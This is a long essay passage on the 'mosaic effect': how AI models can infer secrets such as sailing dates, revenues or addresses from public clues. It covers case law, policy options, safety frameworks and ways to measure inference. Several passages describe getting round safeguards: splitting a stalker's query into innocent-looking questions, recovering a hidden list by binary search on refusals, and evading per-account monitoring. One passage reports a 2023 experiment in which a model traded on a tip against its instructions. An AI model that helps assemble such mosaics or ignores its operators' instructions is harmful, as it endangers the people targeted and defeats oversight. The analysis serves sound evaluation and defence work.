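American judges have gone furthest in treating the loss of this protection as a legal injury in cases about police tracking. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police normally need a warrant to search. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers used a radio beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because anyone could have watched the car on the road.

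Police in Washington later tracked a suspected drug dealer, Antoine Jones, by attaching a GPS device to his car for 28 days. Judge Douglas Ginsburg of the federal appeals court in Washington held that this was a search. He reasoned that a stranger might see any one of Jones's trips but had essentially no chance of seeing them all. He also reasoned that a month of trips revealed things that no single trip could. A woman's visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about her, but if she visits a baby-supply shop a few weeks later, someone who saw both visits might conclude that she is pregnant.

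Judge David Sentelle, of the same court, disagreed. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, he wrote that a driver has no expectation of privacy on a highway, and that "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero". Quist reasons the same way about unclassified documents, and Sentelle's argument has the same flaw.

When the case reached the Supreme Court in 2012 as *United States v. Jones*, the majority relied on the physical intrusion on the car. Five justices also wrote or joined opinions that treated long-term tracking as a search in itself. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that before computers, following someone for weeks was so difficult and costly that police rarely did it, and people had come to expect that they wouldn't. Two officers following a car around the clock for 28 days would work 1,344 hours between them, or about eight months of full-time work for one person, while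 a GPS device can track the car with very little labor. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court applied this reasoning to seven days of location records from a phone company.

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended it to two hours. Police had no suspect in the robbery of a Virginia credit union, so they obtained a warrant that required Google to search its Location History records for phones near the building. These records logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within around 20 metres. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Six of the nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search, but they left a lower court to decide whether the warrant made it lawful. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is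 a Search* (2026) predicts that the ruling won't help Chatrie, because courts normally admit evidence gathered in good faith under a warrant.

### How much is too much?

Orin Kerr, a law professor now at Stanford, objected in 2012 that judges who followed Ginsburg would never be able to say how much tracking was too much. If 28 days of tracking is a search, is 14? Kerr imagined a device that recorded a car's position once a month, at midnight, and asked whether using it for a month would count as a month of tracking or as a single observation. He also raised the case of police who tracked a suspect for five days, stopped, and tracked him for another three a few years later. He asked whether the search happened when police collected the data or only when someone analysed it. He argued that courts should treat a technique as always a search or never one, because the principles for a middle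 ground would be extremely hard to identify and judges could hardly answer all these questions coherently.

One answer is to measure the threshold. *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014) describes a paper, co-written by Renée Hutchins, Tony Jebara and Sebastian Zimmeck, that used machine learning to study when a mosaic forms. This is a good research question but would make an unstable legal standard. If an algorithm needed seven days of data to reveal a suspect's habits this year and two days next year, police could follow the same procedure in both years and break the law only in the second. A commentator at the Cato Institute conceded that Kerr's objections were forceful but argued that some shift towards a mosaic view would be necessary to preserve the Fourth Amendment's practical guarantees.

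In *Chatrie*, the Court kept the concern about cheap surveillance but refused to make a search depend on how long the tracking lasted. The government had proposed exempting short periods of tracking. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, answered with questions much like Kerr's. If the limit were six hours, could an officer ask for a whole morning's data, skip half an hour, and then ask for another six hours? The Court held that police conduct a search whenever they obtain this kind of location history, however little they take.

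Kerr had recommended part of this in his *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), filed as an outsider to the case, where he urged the Court not to rely on the short duration. But he thought there had probably been no search at all, because Chatrie had chosen to switch on Location History. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, he called the opinion surprising and said people may now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* describes the opinion as mainly a modest extension of *Carpenter*.

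The Court's solution would be hard to copy in the submarine case. Kagan could draw a clear line because the records were in one company's database and the police had to demand them. The tug signals and job advertisements are on dozens of open websites, so an equally clear line would forbid a model to read them at all. The Fourth Amendment also restrains the government, which Kagan feared would have "a virtual panopticon" for watching citizens. The navy would be using the same reasoning to restrict what citizens can find out about it.

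Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Chatrie* for other reasons, asked why tracking a man digitally for an hour or two should invade his privacy if an officer could lawfully tail him for the same time. The police might learn the same facts either way. His question is awkward for anyone who holds both that the method makes no difference to the harm and that AI's low cost makes the harm worse, but the two claims are compatible because cost affects how often a harm happens. If working out a sailing date costs $100,000, a few governments will do it. If it costs $10, thousands of people can, although each correct answer is no more dangerous than before.

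### Rivals with their own models

A rule against inferring secrets binds only the people a court can reach. Klein points out that China and Russia also have language models and could train them on stolen documents, possibly including the 1.5 million that Edward Snowden reportedly took from the National Security Agency. He adds that governments learned to hide things from satellites, but nobody yet knows how to hide a secret from a model. Documents published today must also be safe against the better models of a few years from now.

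The strength of this objection depends on who would misuse the secret. Suppose five hostile navies and 95 smugglers, activists and hobbyists all want the submarine's sailing date. Each navy has its own model and could do 100 units of damage. The other 95 each rely on a commercial service and could do one unit. A rule that stopped 80 of the 95 would prevent 80 of the 595 possible units of damage, or about 13%.

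With a protected witness's address, the danger comes from a few violent people rather than foreign navies. Those people probably have nothing better than an ordinary chatbot, so the same rule could prevent most of the harm. Treating inference as acquisition therefore makes most sense for secrets that are dangerous in the hands of people with few resources.

In the retailer case, competing models may make the rule unnecessary. If only one fund knows that a $50 share is worth $54, it can buy cheaply from everyone else. But if ten funds know, they will bid against each other until the price is close to $54, and ordinary investors who sell will receive most of the difference. A rule that stopped nine of the ten from using their models would mainly benefit the tenth.

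### A list that gives the secrets away

Suppose Congress made it a crime to infer the actual date a navy ship will sail. A student who concluded that a ship would sail on the 14th could not tell whether she had committed the crime, because only the navy would know whether she was right. The navy could warn her by publishing a list of forbidden dates, but that would reveal the schedule. If prosecutors charged only the students who were right, every charge would confirm a date.

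If the navy gave the list to AI companies in confidence and had their models refuse to discuss the dates on it, a user could still work out a date from the refusals. She could ask whether the submarine will sail in the first half of the year, treat a refusal as a yes, and keep halving the range. Nine questions are enough to pick one day out of 365. Scrambling the list with a hash function, like the one in the story of the elliptic-curve seeds, wouldn't protect it either. Anyone who obtained the scrambled list could run all 365 dates through the same function and see which ones matched.

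The problem is just as bad in the retailer example. Suppose twenty analysts publish revenue estimates, and a law forbids accurate ones. A month later the retailer announces revenue of 1,125 million. The analyst who predicted 1,124 million has broken the law, and the one who predicted 1,060 million hasn't.

Congress avoided this difficulty with nuclear weapons by protecting a whole subject. A physicist can tell that she is designing a bomb without knowing whether it would work, so she has fair warning even without a list of what is secret. The subject is also narrow enough that few people enter it by accident. A similar law protecting "the movements of warships" would give equally clear warning, but it would also apply to ferry passengers, harbour pilots, and people whose guesses about those movements were wrong.

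The majority in *Chatrie* had a similar concern. It rejected one of the government's proposed tests partly because neither police nor phone users could have known its result in advance, "which is when the knowledge is useful". It also quoted an older decision's statement that a search "is good or bad when it starts", whatever it turns up. A law that made an inference illegal only if the conclusion turned out to be a secret would fail both standards.

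### What journalists and researchers would lose

American courts strongly protect people who publish true information that they obtained lawfully. In *Smith v. Daily Mail Publishing Co.* (1979), two West Virginia newspapers named a 14-year-old accused of shooting a schoolmate. Their reporters had learned his name by asking witnesses and officials at the scene. State law made it a crime for a newspaper to print the name without a court's permission. The Supreme Court held that a state may not punish the publication of true, lawfully obtained information unless it must do so to further an interest "of the highest order". A wartime sailing date could meet that standard, but a retailer's quarterly revenue almost certainly could not.

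The loss to journalism could be serious. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public photographs, videos and maps, traced the missile launcher that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 to a particular Russian brigade. An international team of police and prosecutors later reached the same conclusion. Russia presumably regarded the launcher's movements as a military secret. An American law need not protect Russian secrets, but if the United States punished its own citizens for this kind of work, other governments could cite its example to justify doing the same.

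A supporter of the rule could reply that it would allow governments to publish more, because officials might be less afraid to release documents if the law stopped readers from combining them. That would be a real benefit, but officials mostly fear foreign intelligence services, which would ignore the law. Officials would probably withhold the documents anyway, and the public would lose both those documents and the right to draw conclusions from the published ones.

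The rule is easier to accept for nuclear weapons, because a journalist can report on an arms programme without publishing a workable design. But reporting on naval deployments or company finances often consists of the conclusions the rule would forbid.

### Three possible rules

A legislature could leave all conclusions drawn from public facts unrestricted, protect certain conclusions regardless of their source, or restrict dangerous capabilities and uses without restricting the information itself.

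| Rule | Submarine | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions are free to all | The student may keep and publish the date. The navy has to change its plans or hide the clues. | The investor may trade on the estimate. |
| Certain conclusions are protected | The student may not publish the date, even if she worked it out with pencil and paper. | The investor may not trade on a reliable estimate until the retailer announces its results. |
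| Capabilities and uses are restricted | The student may keep the date but may not give it to a hostile navy. The state may restrict services that track warships for paying customers. | The investor may trade, but may not have an agent coax confidential sales figures out of store managers. |

Judge Hand came close to the first rule in *Heine*, at least for facts that the armed services had never tried to guard, and the Supreme Court did the same for finance in *Dirks*. Justice Alito gave another version in his *Chatrie* dissent, writing that Chatrie "does not 'own' historical facts about his movements", even if he owned the record of them. If Chatrie had written a private memoir of his crimes, Alito argued, the police could still have asked its proofreader whether Chatrie was at the credit union. By analogy, the navy owns its schedule but not the fact that a submarine will sail on the 14th.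 This rule is clear and does not burden journalism, but it would leave the witness's address and a working bomb design unprotected.

Congress adopted the second rule for nuclear weapons, and Norway's courts applied something like it to the two peace researchers. It suits subjects that are narrow and easy to recognise, especially if a single person with few resources could do enormous harm. A sailing date meets neither condition, since many innocent people watch ships and the most dangerous readers are foreign navies. In the retailer's case, the rule would punish investors for reaching correct conclusions.

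Anthropic defended a version of the third rule in its dispute with the Pentagon. As Just Security recounts, Anthropic's contract prohibited the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted to replace those limits with permission for "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, the Pentagon moved to blacklist it from defence contracts, and Anthropic sued. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act takes a similar approach to data. It would stop federal agencies from buying certain sensitive records that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but it would not make those records secret. The bill passed the House of Representatives in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. Lopez (2026), in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, warns that without legislation the Chatrie ruling may be a high-water mark for digital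 privacy.

The third rule gives the most sensible results in both cases. It doesn't require anyone to know whether a guess is correct, and it applies mainly to people who intend harm or who run powerful systems. Like the other rules, it cannot stop a hostile navy from using its own model.

The weakness of banning a use is that somebody has to define it. OpenAI has said its Pentagon deal bans mass domestic surveillance. If the government doesn't count analyzing purchased location records as surveillance, that ban may still allow most of the activity. A ban on "tracking warships for a hostile navy" would be just as open to argument, because the same service can help a port avoid collisions, and a customer who works for a foreign navy is unlikely to say so.

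## Testing what a model can infer

A legislature that wanted to restrict dangerous capabilities would need a way to measure them. The simplest test of the submarine model is to check whether each fact in its answer is already public. The tug positions, job advertisements and satellite images all are, so a tester who checked only those would clear the model. Checking the date as well would show that it is not on any public page, but that would also be true of a date the model had made up.

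The same test can also produce false alarms. Perhaps no web page states that the submarine is longer than the harbour's pilot boat, but anyone, including an enemy, can look up both lengths and compare them without a model.

A better measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with their best alternative. In a hypothetical trial, each team gets public documents about 40 fictional harbours and, for each harbour, either names a departure date or declines to answer.

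| Team | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with a search engine | 4 | 10 | 26 |
| Novices with a search engine and the model | 18 | 14 | 8 |
| Skilled analysts with a search engine | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Skilled analysts with a search engine and the model | 22 | 5 | 13 |

The uplift from the model depends on who is using it and what other help they can afford. The novices find 14 more dates with the model. But the analysts found 16 without it, so the model adds only two for a novice who could have afforded to hire them. A hostile navy already has analysts, so its gain is the six extra dates they find with the model.

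The novices with the model found slightly more dates than the unaided analysts, but only 56% of the dates they named were right, compared with 80% for the analysts. Someone deciding where to send a patrol boat might prefer the analysts' shorter list because it had fewer mistakes.

### The baselines AI companies use

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish safety frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. All three companies consider what people could do without the model, but they make different assumptions about what those people would use instead.

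OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks into three tiers. The lowest is for models that provide "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", or only minor help. OpenAI's first example is a model that "aggregates publicly available information within distinct domains". The next tier is for models that give novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". This includes providing information that a non-specialist would struggle to get from the open internet or manuals, so a model can rank above the lowest tier even if every fact it uses is public. OpenAI does not say where it would put a model that aggregates across domains, as most mosaics require. The submarine case, for example, combines shipping data, recruitment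 and satellite photography.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, Google considers whether a model would help people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. A footnote defines "additional" as "relative to a baseline without generative AI". When deciding whether to release a model, Google also considers what other public models can do. If a rival's model is just as capable and has few protections, Google reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk.

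Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, sets its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons at whether a model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now a barrier to making them. With only the best AI models of 2023, a well-funded team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. This threshold comes closest to a test of inference, because a specialist's value lies largely in seeing what many published papers imply together.

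Companies have a good reason to compare new models with old tools. If each model were compared only with its predecessor, ten models in a row could each add four percentage points to people's success rate without any of them looking alarming, though together they would add 40. Google's release rule has this weakness, because two companies could each excuse a release by pointing to the other's model. But an old baseline is awkward to test because search engines now write AI answers, so the comparison group needs a version of the web that hardly anyone still uses. It is also the wrong baseline for trade-secret law, where the question is what outsiders can easily find with the tools they have.

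None of the three frameworks covers the submarine case. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and the sinking of a large submarine could exceed both. But it applies this standard only to hacking, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control over AI, none of which includes working out military secrets. Google's and Anthropic's lists also leave it out. OpenAI has a separate policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting this policy in August 2026 after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for hacking.

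The frameworks are more useful on how thoroughly a test should draw out a model's abilities. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, and Google tries to test models with the extra software users are likely to build around them. The profiling agents described earlier show how much that software can matter.

### Answers that arrive later, and answers the tester invents

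Company results are well suited to testing inference because thousands of firms publish exact figures on known dates. A tester collects web pages about 100 retailers before they announce their revenue, gives the pages to the model, stores its estimates where nobody can change them, and later compares them with the announced figures. A tester who can't wait can use last year's results and a model whose training data ends before the announcements. The search tool must then exclude pages from after the announcements, which is hard because websites often edit old pages without changing the date.

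Wall Street analysts' existing forecasts provide a human comparison. If the model were no better than the average analyst forecast, it would be closer to the true figure about half the time, and would be closer for 60 or more of the 100 retailers only about 3% of the time. But the 3% figure assumes 100 independent tests, and retailers' results in the same quarter are related. If a warm December hurts coat sales everywhere, a model that happened to guess low will look accurate on every clothing chain at once, so a convincing test needs several quarters.

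This method only works for secrets that their holders eventually publish, and navies publish few. For other secrets, a tester can invent a scenario. The tester makes up a harbour, picks the 14th as the date a submarine sails, and spreads clues to the date over several documents, such as a tug crew's rota, a road closure notice and a caterer's order. The tester then mixes these with many documents that have nothing to do with the submarine. No model can have memorised the answer, because the tester invented the harbour and the sailing date for the test.

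The tester then gives the model each document alone, to confirm that none reveals the date, and then the full set. Finally, the tester gives it the set with one essential clue removed. If the model names the 14th from the full set and declines to answer from the incomplete one, it has probably combined the clues. If it names the 14th both times, it has either guessed or used a hint the tester left by accident.

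A writer who plants a secret in test data knows the answer and tends to leave clear clues, while data from a real harbour includes irrelevant details such as cruise liners and broken cranes. Success with planted secrets shows that a model can make a certain kind of inference, but its success rate in a real harbour will probably be lower.

### Chance, confidence and false alarms

Guessing can make a model look impressive. If a question has twenty equally likely answers and the model may name five, five picked at random will include the right one 25% of the time.

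If a model works out a share *k* of the secrets on such a test and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*), which is 40% when *k* is only 20%. If the test is short, even 20% may be an overestimate, because a model could score 40% by guessing alone. With twenty questions, random guessing gets eight or more right about one time in ten. With 200 questions, it would get 80 or more right less than once in 100,000 tests.

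Guessing is easier when some answers are more likely than others, as they usually are. If a ship might call next at any of twenty ports, and five of them receive 70% of all visits, a program that always names those five will score 70%. Evaluators should therefore compare a model's score with the best score anyone could get without reading the documents.

A good test also has the model state how confident it is in each answer. The Brier score, which weather forecasters have used for decades, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Suppose two models each get about 45% of dates right. The first always gives a confidence of 45% and scores about 0.25, while the second always gives 99.8% and scores about 0.55. They are equally good at finding dates, but only the first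 model's confidence gives a user a fair idea of whether to act on an answer.

Finally, some of the document sets should contain no secret, because a test in which every set has one can't measure how often a model reports secrets that aren't there. Suppose ten of 100 sets contain a planted secret. A model finds eight of the ten, but it also reports a secret in 18 of the 90 empty sets. Only eight of its 26 reports, or 31%, are genuine.

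### Measuring what a public footprint reveals

In *Reading Is Not Leaking*, Al Ameen (2026) measured how much of an organisation's private business outsiders could infer from public documents about it, such as filings, product pages and job advertisements. Six systems, four of them language models, tried to answer 128 questions about sixteen invented firms, on matters such as customers, suppliers, hiring and pending deals.

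For 56 of the 128 questions, no system ever gave a correct answer. A program that ignored the documents and always gave the most common answer to each question was right in 479 of 1,842 cases (26%). This kind of guessing accounted for most of every system's score.

Al Ameen therefore treats a score as the sum of two parts. The first is the leakage rate (the share of questions whose answers the public record supports) multiplied by the reading accuracy (the share of those questions that the system gets right). The second is the number of lucky guesses on the remaining questions, as a share of all questions.

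Separating the questions whose answers the record supports from the rest can reverse a ranking of systems. Suppose the record supports the answers to 40 of 100 questions. One system gets 30 of those right and correctly guesses 15 of the other 60, so it scores 45%. Another gets 36 of the 40 right and declines to answer the rest, so it scores 36%. The second system ranks lower overall, even though it draws more correct answers from the record and gives no wrong ones.

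To find out where systems fail, Al Ameen took questions that none of them had answered, added documents that plainly stated the answers, and traced where each fact got lost. This is a simpler use of planting than the invented harbour, since it tests whether a system notices a written fact. Al Ameen describes it as a ceiling, not an estimate of real leakage.

The systems also had to give evidence for their answers. One of them, Al Ameen's own program, runs on a laptop without a language model and builds each answer from passages it has found. Its certified answers were correct in 93% of the cases that the scoring could settle, compared with 49% to 73% for answers that the language models backed with a quotation. The language models produced quotations alongside their answers rather than deriving the answers from them. When the record included articles in ordinary prose, the quoted evidence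 established the answer in only 18% to 56% of cases for the language models and 70% for the program. A tester who accepts a quotation as proof of an inference will therefore count many guesses as inferences.

The 93% figure calls for some caution because the firms were invented and Al Ameen had read about them many times while building the program. A trial on a real company measured how many questions the program could answer, but not how many it got right. No one had checked, question by question, which answers the record supported, so the study gives only bounds on the leakage rate. For some of the 56 unanswered questions, the documents may have contained answers that all six systems missed.

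The method is also difficult to apply to the submarine. Al Ameen counts an answer as supported if the record states or entails it, and an odd tug movement does neither. For secrets inferred from weak clues, the Brier score is a more natural measure than sorting answers into supported and unsupported.

The same study tested a defence that replaces a revealing statement with a true but vaguer one. A firm might change "312 hospitals" to "hospitals", for example. The defence stopped all four language models from inferring any fact that a single document had given away, and it needed 40% less editing than deletion. That is encouraging for firms that say too much on one page, but the submarine's date comes from many pages, few of which the navy wrote. In a test on sixteen invented people, decoy information halved the number of correct answers from the program it was designed to fool but didn't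 work on a second program. Testing a defence against only one model may therefore badly overstate how well it works.

### Who can mark the answers?

Al Ameen could grade every answer because the firms were invented. When a secret is real, usually only its holder can confirm whether the model found it. The elliptic-curve seeds were an exception, since anyone could run the generator and compare the output.

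The navy's grading of a model's answers is sensitive too. If an official confirms a model's guess that a ship will sail on the 14th, that guess from public clues becomes as good as the schedule. Even a total score can reveal something. If the navy announced that a model had correctly named nine of the navy's last ten sailing dates, everyone with access to that model would know to trust the next date it gave. A score of one out of ten would help an enemy less, but it would still help it avoid some wasted patrols.

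The navy could limit the damage by using last year's sailings and publishing only whether the model had exceeded a set threshold. Similarly, an agency about to release a fuller version of a redacted report could first ask a model to fill in the gaps. An enemy would still learn from the result roughly how well the method works, so officials may decide to classify the result anyway, as the Livermore laboratory did with that of the Nth Country Experiment.

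Nuclear weapons are still the clearest example. OpenAI says that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context" and that it will work with national security officials on how to assess the risk. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after American nuclear weapons, had already begun testing Anthropic's Claude in April 2024 to see whether it would share dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading model.

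In 2025 the two organisations were able to publish some results. They built a classifier, a program that labels conversations about nuclear topics as harmless or worrying. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the NNSA supplied a list of warning signs and checked the classifier's labels for more than 300 invented prompts. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier correctly labelled all the harmless exchanges and almost 95% of the worrying ones. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* offers the approach as a blueprint for other developers.

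The NNSA could mark these prompts without confirming any fact about a weapon, because it only had to say whether a question was worrying. For the same reason, the 95% measures how often the classifier recognises a dangerous question, not whether Claude could have worked out the answer.

The partnership's position became uncertain in early 2026. In February, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks and in the national laboratories. By March 6, its dispute with the Pentagon had escalated. Salem (2026) reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology. Taken literally, the order would also stop the NNSA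 from testing whether that technology is dangerous.

### Testing in secret

Other parts of the American government took up model testing that summer, mostly out of public view. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing leading models in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. The NSA has a key role in the programme. Its deputy director did not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) describes the safety measures that officials and companies were discussing as secret, and reports that lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

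Britain has its own testing body, the AI Security Institute. In late September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get access to new models from either company, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Lack of access matters more for testing inference than for testing most other abilities, because American officials can test for Britain whether a model helps with hacking, but only British officials can fully check its answers about British submarines.

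Agencies have good reasons to test models in secret. They can use real secrets and staff who recognise a correct answer, and they don't have to publish a guide to what models can find. But an agency that both holds the secrets and marks the answers may have reasons to hide or exaggerate what a model can do. The NSA collects foreign intelligence, so it could use a model that is good at inferring other countries' secrets, and might prefer not to reveal that ability. An agency that wanted to withhold more records could exaggerate the same ability, and outsiders couldn't check its claim, just as they can't when an agency makes the mosaic argument in court. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs "entirely on the basis of institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence", and the same objection applies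 to secret test results.

Embedding outside assessors in an AI company allows partial scrutiny. In November 2026 OpenAI let four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for a secure environment, conflicts of interest, settling disputes and publishing findings. These assessors study how models behave and how OpenAI monitors them. They don't test whether models can infer secrets, but assessors with security clearances could do so in much the same way.

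Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports, and when it sends a report for full external review, the reviewers must say publicly whether the redactions are reasonable. This should deter a company from hiding an embarrassing result behind a vague claim of sensitivity. It works less well for classified results, because reviewers' copies may omit whatever the law forbids Anthropic to share. A reviewer without a clearance might therefore never see the most important result.

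Governments could get more from secret tests by pairing them with open ones. An agency would test several models on both a public set of planted secrets, which anyone could repeat, and a classified set based on real secrets. It would then publish only whether the models ranked in the same order on both, which would not confirm any of the classified answers. Outsiders could reasonably use the public test as a substitute for the classified one if the orders matched, and would know not to rely on it if they differed. With only four models, two unrelated tests would still produce the same order one time in 24, so the agency would need to repeat the comparison as new models appeared.

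## Rules for what deployed systems may combine and say

A company whose tests show that its model can uncover secrets still has to decide where to intervene. It can limit the sources the model reads, check each request, check each answer, review what one user has asked over time, or choose who may use the model.

Suppose a violent man is looking for a witness who has moved to a town with 20,000 homes. In her posts, she shows the view from her window, complains about the number 9 bus and mentions renting a place in March. He asks a model which streets have that view, which streets are near the bus route, and which homes landlords rented out in March. The first list covers 400 homes, the second 3,000 and the third 150. If the three facts are unrelated, an average of 0.45 other homes will be on all three lists, so more often than not hers will be the only one.

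Suppose someone tries to identify a particular home by asking a model three questions, each of which leaves at least 150 homes, and then comparing the lists himself. Checking each request separately would allow all three, because a tourist, a commuter or a tenant might ask the same questions. Checking the answers would also allow them, because the model never combines the lists. Someone reviewing his whole record might notice the pattern, but a person looking for a flat would leave much the same record. If he put each question to a different company's model, no company would have the full record.

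| Where the rule applies | Mosaics it can stop | Mosaics it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sources the model may read | Those that need a restricted piece, such as Huang's card data | Those made wholly from public pages, such as the sailing date |
| A single request | Those a user asks for outright | Those a user splits into ordinary questions |
| The answer | Those the model completes and states | Those the user completes, and secrets the checker can't recognise |
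| One user's record | Those split within one account | Those split across accounts or companies |
| Who has access | Those sought by people the company can identify and exclude | Those sought by approved users, or by anyone with another model |

### Sources and permissions

Financial firms have the most experience of controlling sources, because they already keep merger bankers' files away from traders. Michael and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI. They would separate data by deal team, client or contractual restriction, encrypt restricted data separately, and require approval before a model uses it for research or trading. A firm should also record where each restricted data set came from, which people and systems may use it, and when it arrived, since old information is less likely to be material. Permissions should apply to the people who query a model as well as to the model,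 because a research analyst who cannot open the merger team's files might otherwise get their contents by asking the merger team's model.

The same lawyers recommend an audit trail, which could help a firm show that a trade did not depend on restricted information. They advise against relying only on written instructions to the model and cite the 2023 experiment in which a model traded on a tip despite such instructions.

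These controls would probably have stopped Huang, but they do less to stop an agent from combining sources it is allowed to read. Luke Norris, head of the software company Kamiwaza, gives an example in an interview, *Breaking Down “The Mosaic Effect”* (Alger, 2026). An agent with legitimate access to a firm's staff directory, project assignments and calendars could infer from all three that layoffs are coming. Norris wants software to take into account why an agent is asking and what it has already read. That is sensible, though he has a commercial interest in the problem, and the software would still need some way to recognise which combinations are sensitive, which is also difficult for people who write classification guides.

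The US Justice Department avoids it by counting. Under its Data Security Program, which took effect in April 2025, Americans generally may not sell bulk sensitive data about other Americans to buyers linked to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. Data counts as bulk if it covers more than:

- 100 people, for human genomes;
- 1,000 people, for fingerprints and other biometric identifiers, or for other biological data such as protein profiles;
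- 1,000 devices, for precise locations;
- 10,000 people, for health or financial data;
- 100,000 people, for linked identifiers such as names and device numbers.

The department adds up a seller's deals with the same buyer over twelve months, so ten sales of 200 phones' locations count as 2,000. It also applies the lowest relevant threshold to mixed data, and data still counts if the seller removes the names. The rule is rare in treating a collection as more dangerous than its parts and in making it harder to stay under a threshold by splitting sales. But it exempts data that is lawfully available to the public in government records or widely distributed media. A foreign company could therefore use a model to profile a million Americans from open web pages without approaching the thresholds, because they measure the data sold and not what a reader can infer.

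### Requests and answers

AI companies mostly define their rules about private people by what the user is doing. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids customers from using agents to track people's online activity or movements without notice or consent, or to compile personal information into profiles based on protected or sensitive characteristics. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes an OpenAI policy against classifying people by their behaviour or traits, including "profiling, or inferring sensitive attributes". OpenAI's wording covers the inference itself, so it applies even when the posts a model read were public.

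The witness's pursuer would be breaking rules like these, but none of his three questions would show it. A written policy also has little effect unless the model or a filter enforces it. The profiling agent that Chen and colleagues built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ran into refusals only 3% of the time, though the people it profiled had consented.

The nuclear filter that Anthropic developed with the NNSA enforces a rule based on subject matter. The NNSA wrote its list of warning signs at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it. In tests on invented prompts, the filter caught 94.8% of worrying exchanges with no false alarms, and Anthropic puts its overall accuracy at 96.2%.

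Those figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were worrying. If the test used the 300 or so prompts that FedScoop mentions, only about 80 were harmless. A filter that wrongly flags 2% of harmless exchanges would still have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of those 80.

Even a 2% false-positive rate would matter, because real users seldom ask about building bombs. If one nuclear conversation in 1,000 were worrying, then out of a million such conversations the filter would catch 948 of the 1,000 worrying ones and also flag nearly 20,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct.

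Anthropic runs the filter on a share of Claude's traffic but gives no rates for real conversations. It reports that the filter caught worrying questions from its own testers, who didn't know the filter was running. The filter also wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons when events in the Middle East put the subject in the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussions of current events.

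Like Congress's rule on nuclear weapons, the filter depends on the subject being easy to recognise. It would work less well against someone whose questions each seemed to be about ordinary metalworking or electronics.

### A record of one user's requests

The mistaken flags show that a longer record can clear people as well as incriminate them. But a record can help catch a mosaic only if it contains the right information. American intelligence agencies already log searches for Americans in communications collected under Section 702, a surveillance law aimed at foreigners abroad. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains how language models weaken that safeguard. The log records the names and email addresses that analysts type. An analyst can ask a model who is organising a protest without typing a name, and the model may answer with one, even from messages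 that never use the word "protest".

Agencies also mask Americans' names in reports with labels such as "USP1", and an analyst must file a request to see a name. A model may work out the name from context without a request. A useful record would therefore have to include what the model retrieved and concluded as well as what the analyst typed.

Such a record is itself sensitive. A list of everything a lawyer, reporter or company has asked a model would reveal far more than the CIA's journal subscription in *CIA v. Sims*.

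### What an agent's searches give away

Research agents create a list of this kind whenever they read private files and then search the web. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the searches reveal. Most of its 1,001 chains of questions required an agent to use both public web pages and invented documents from one of three companies.

In one example, an agent searches twice for how much online traffic grew in 2020 at a company called Lee's Market. It finds the answer, 15%, in a private file. The next question depends on that number, so the agent's third search includes "15%". Nobody would learn the growth figure from any one search, but someone who saw all three could guess it.

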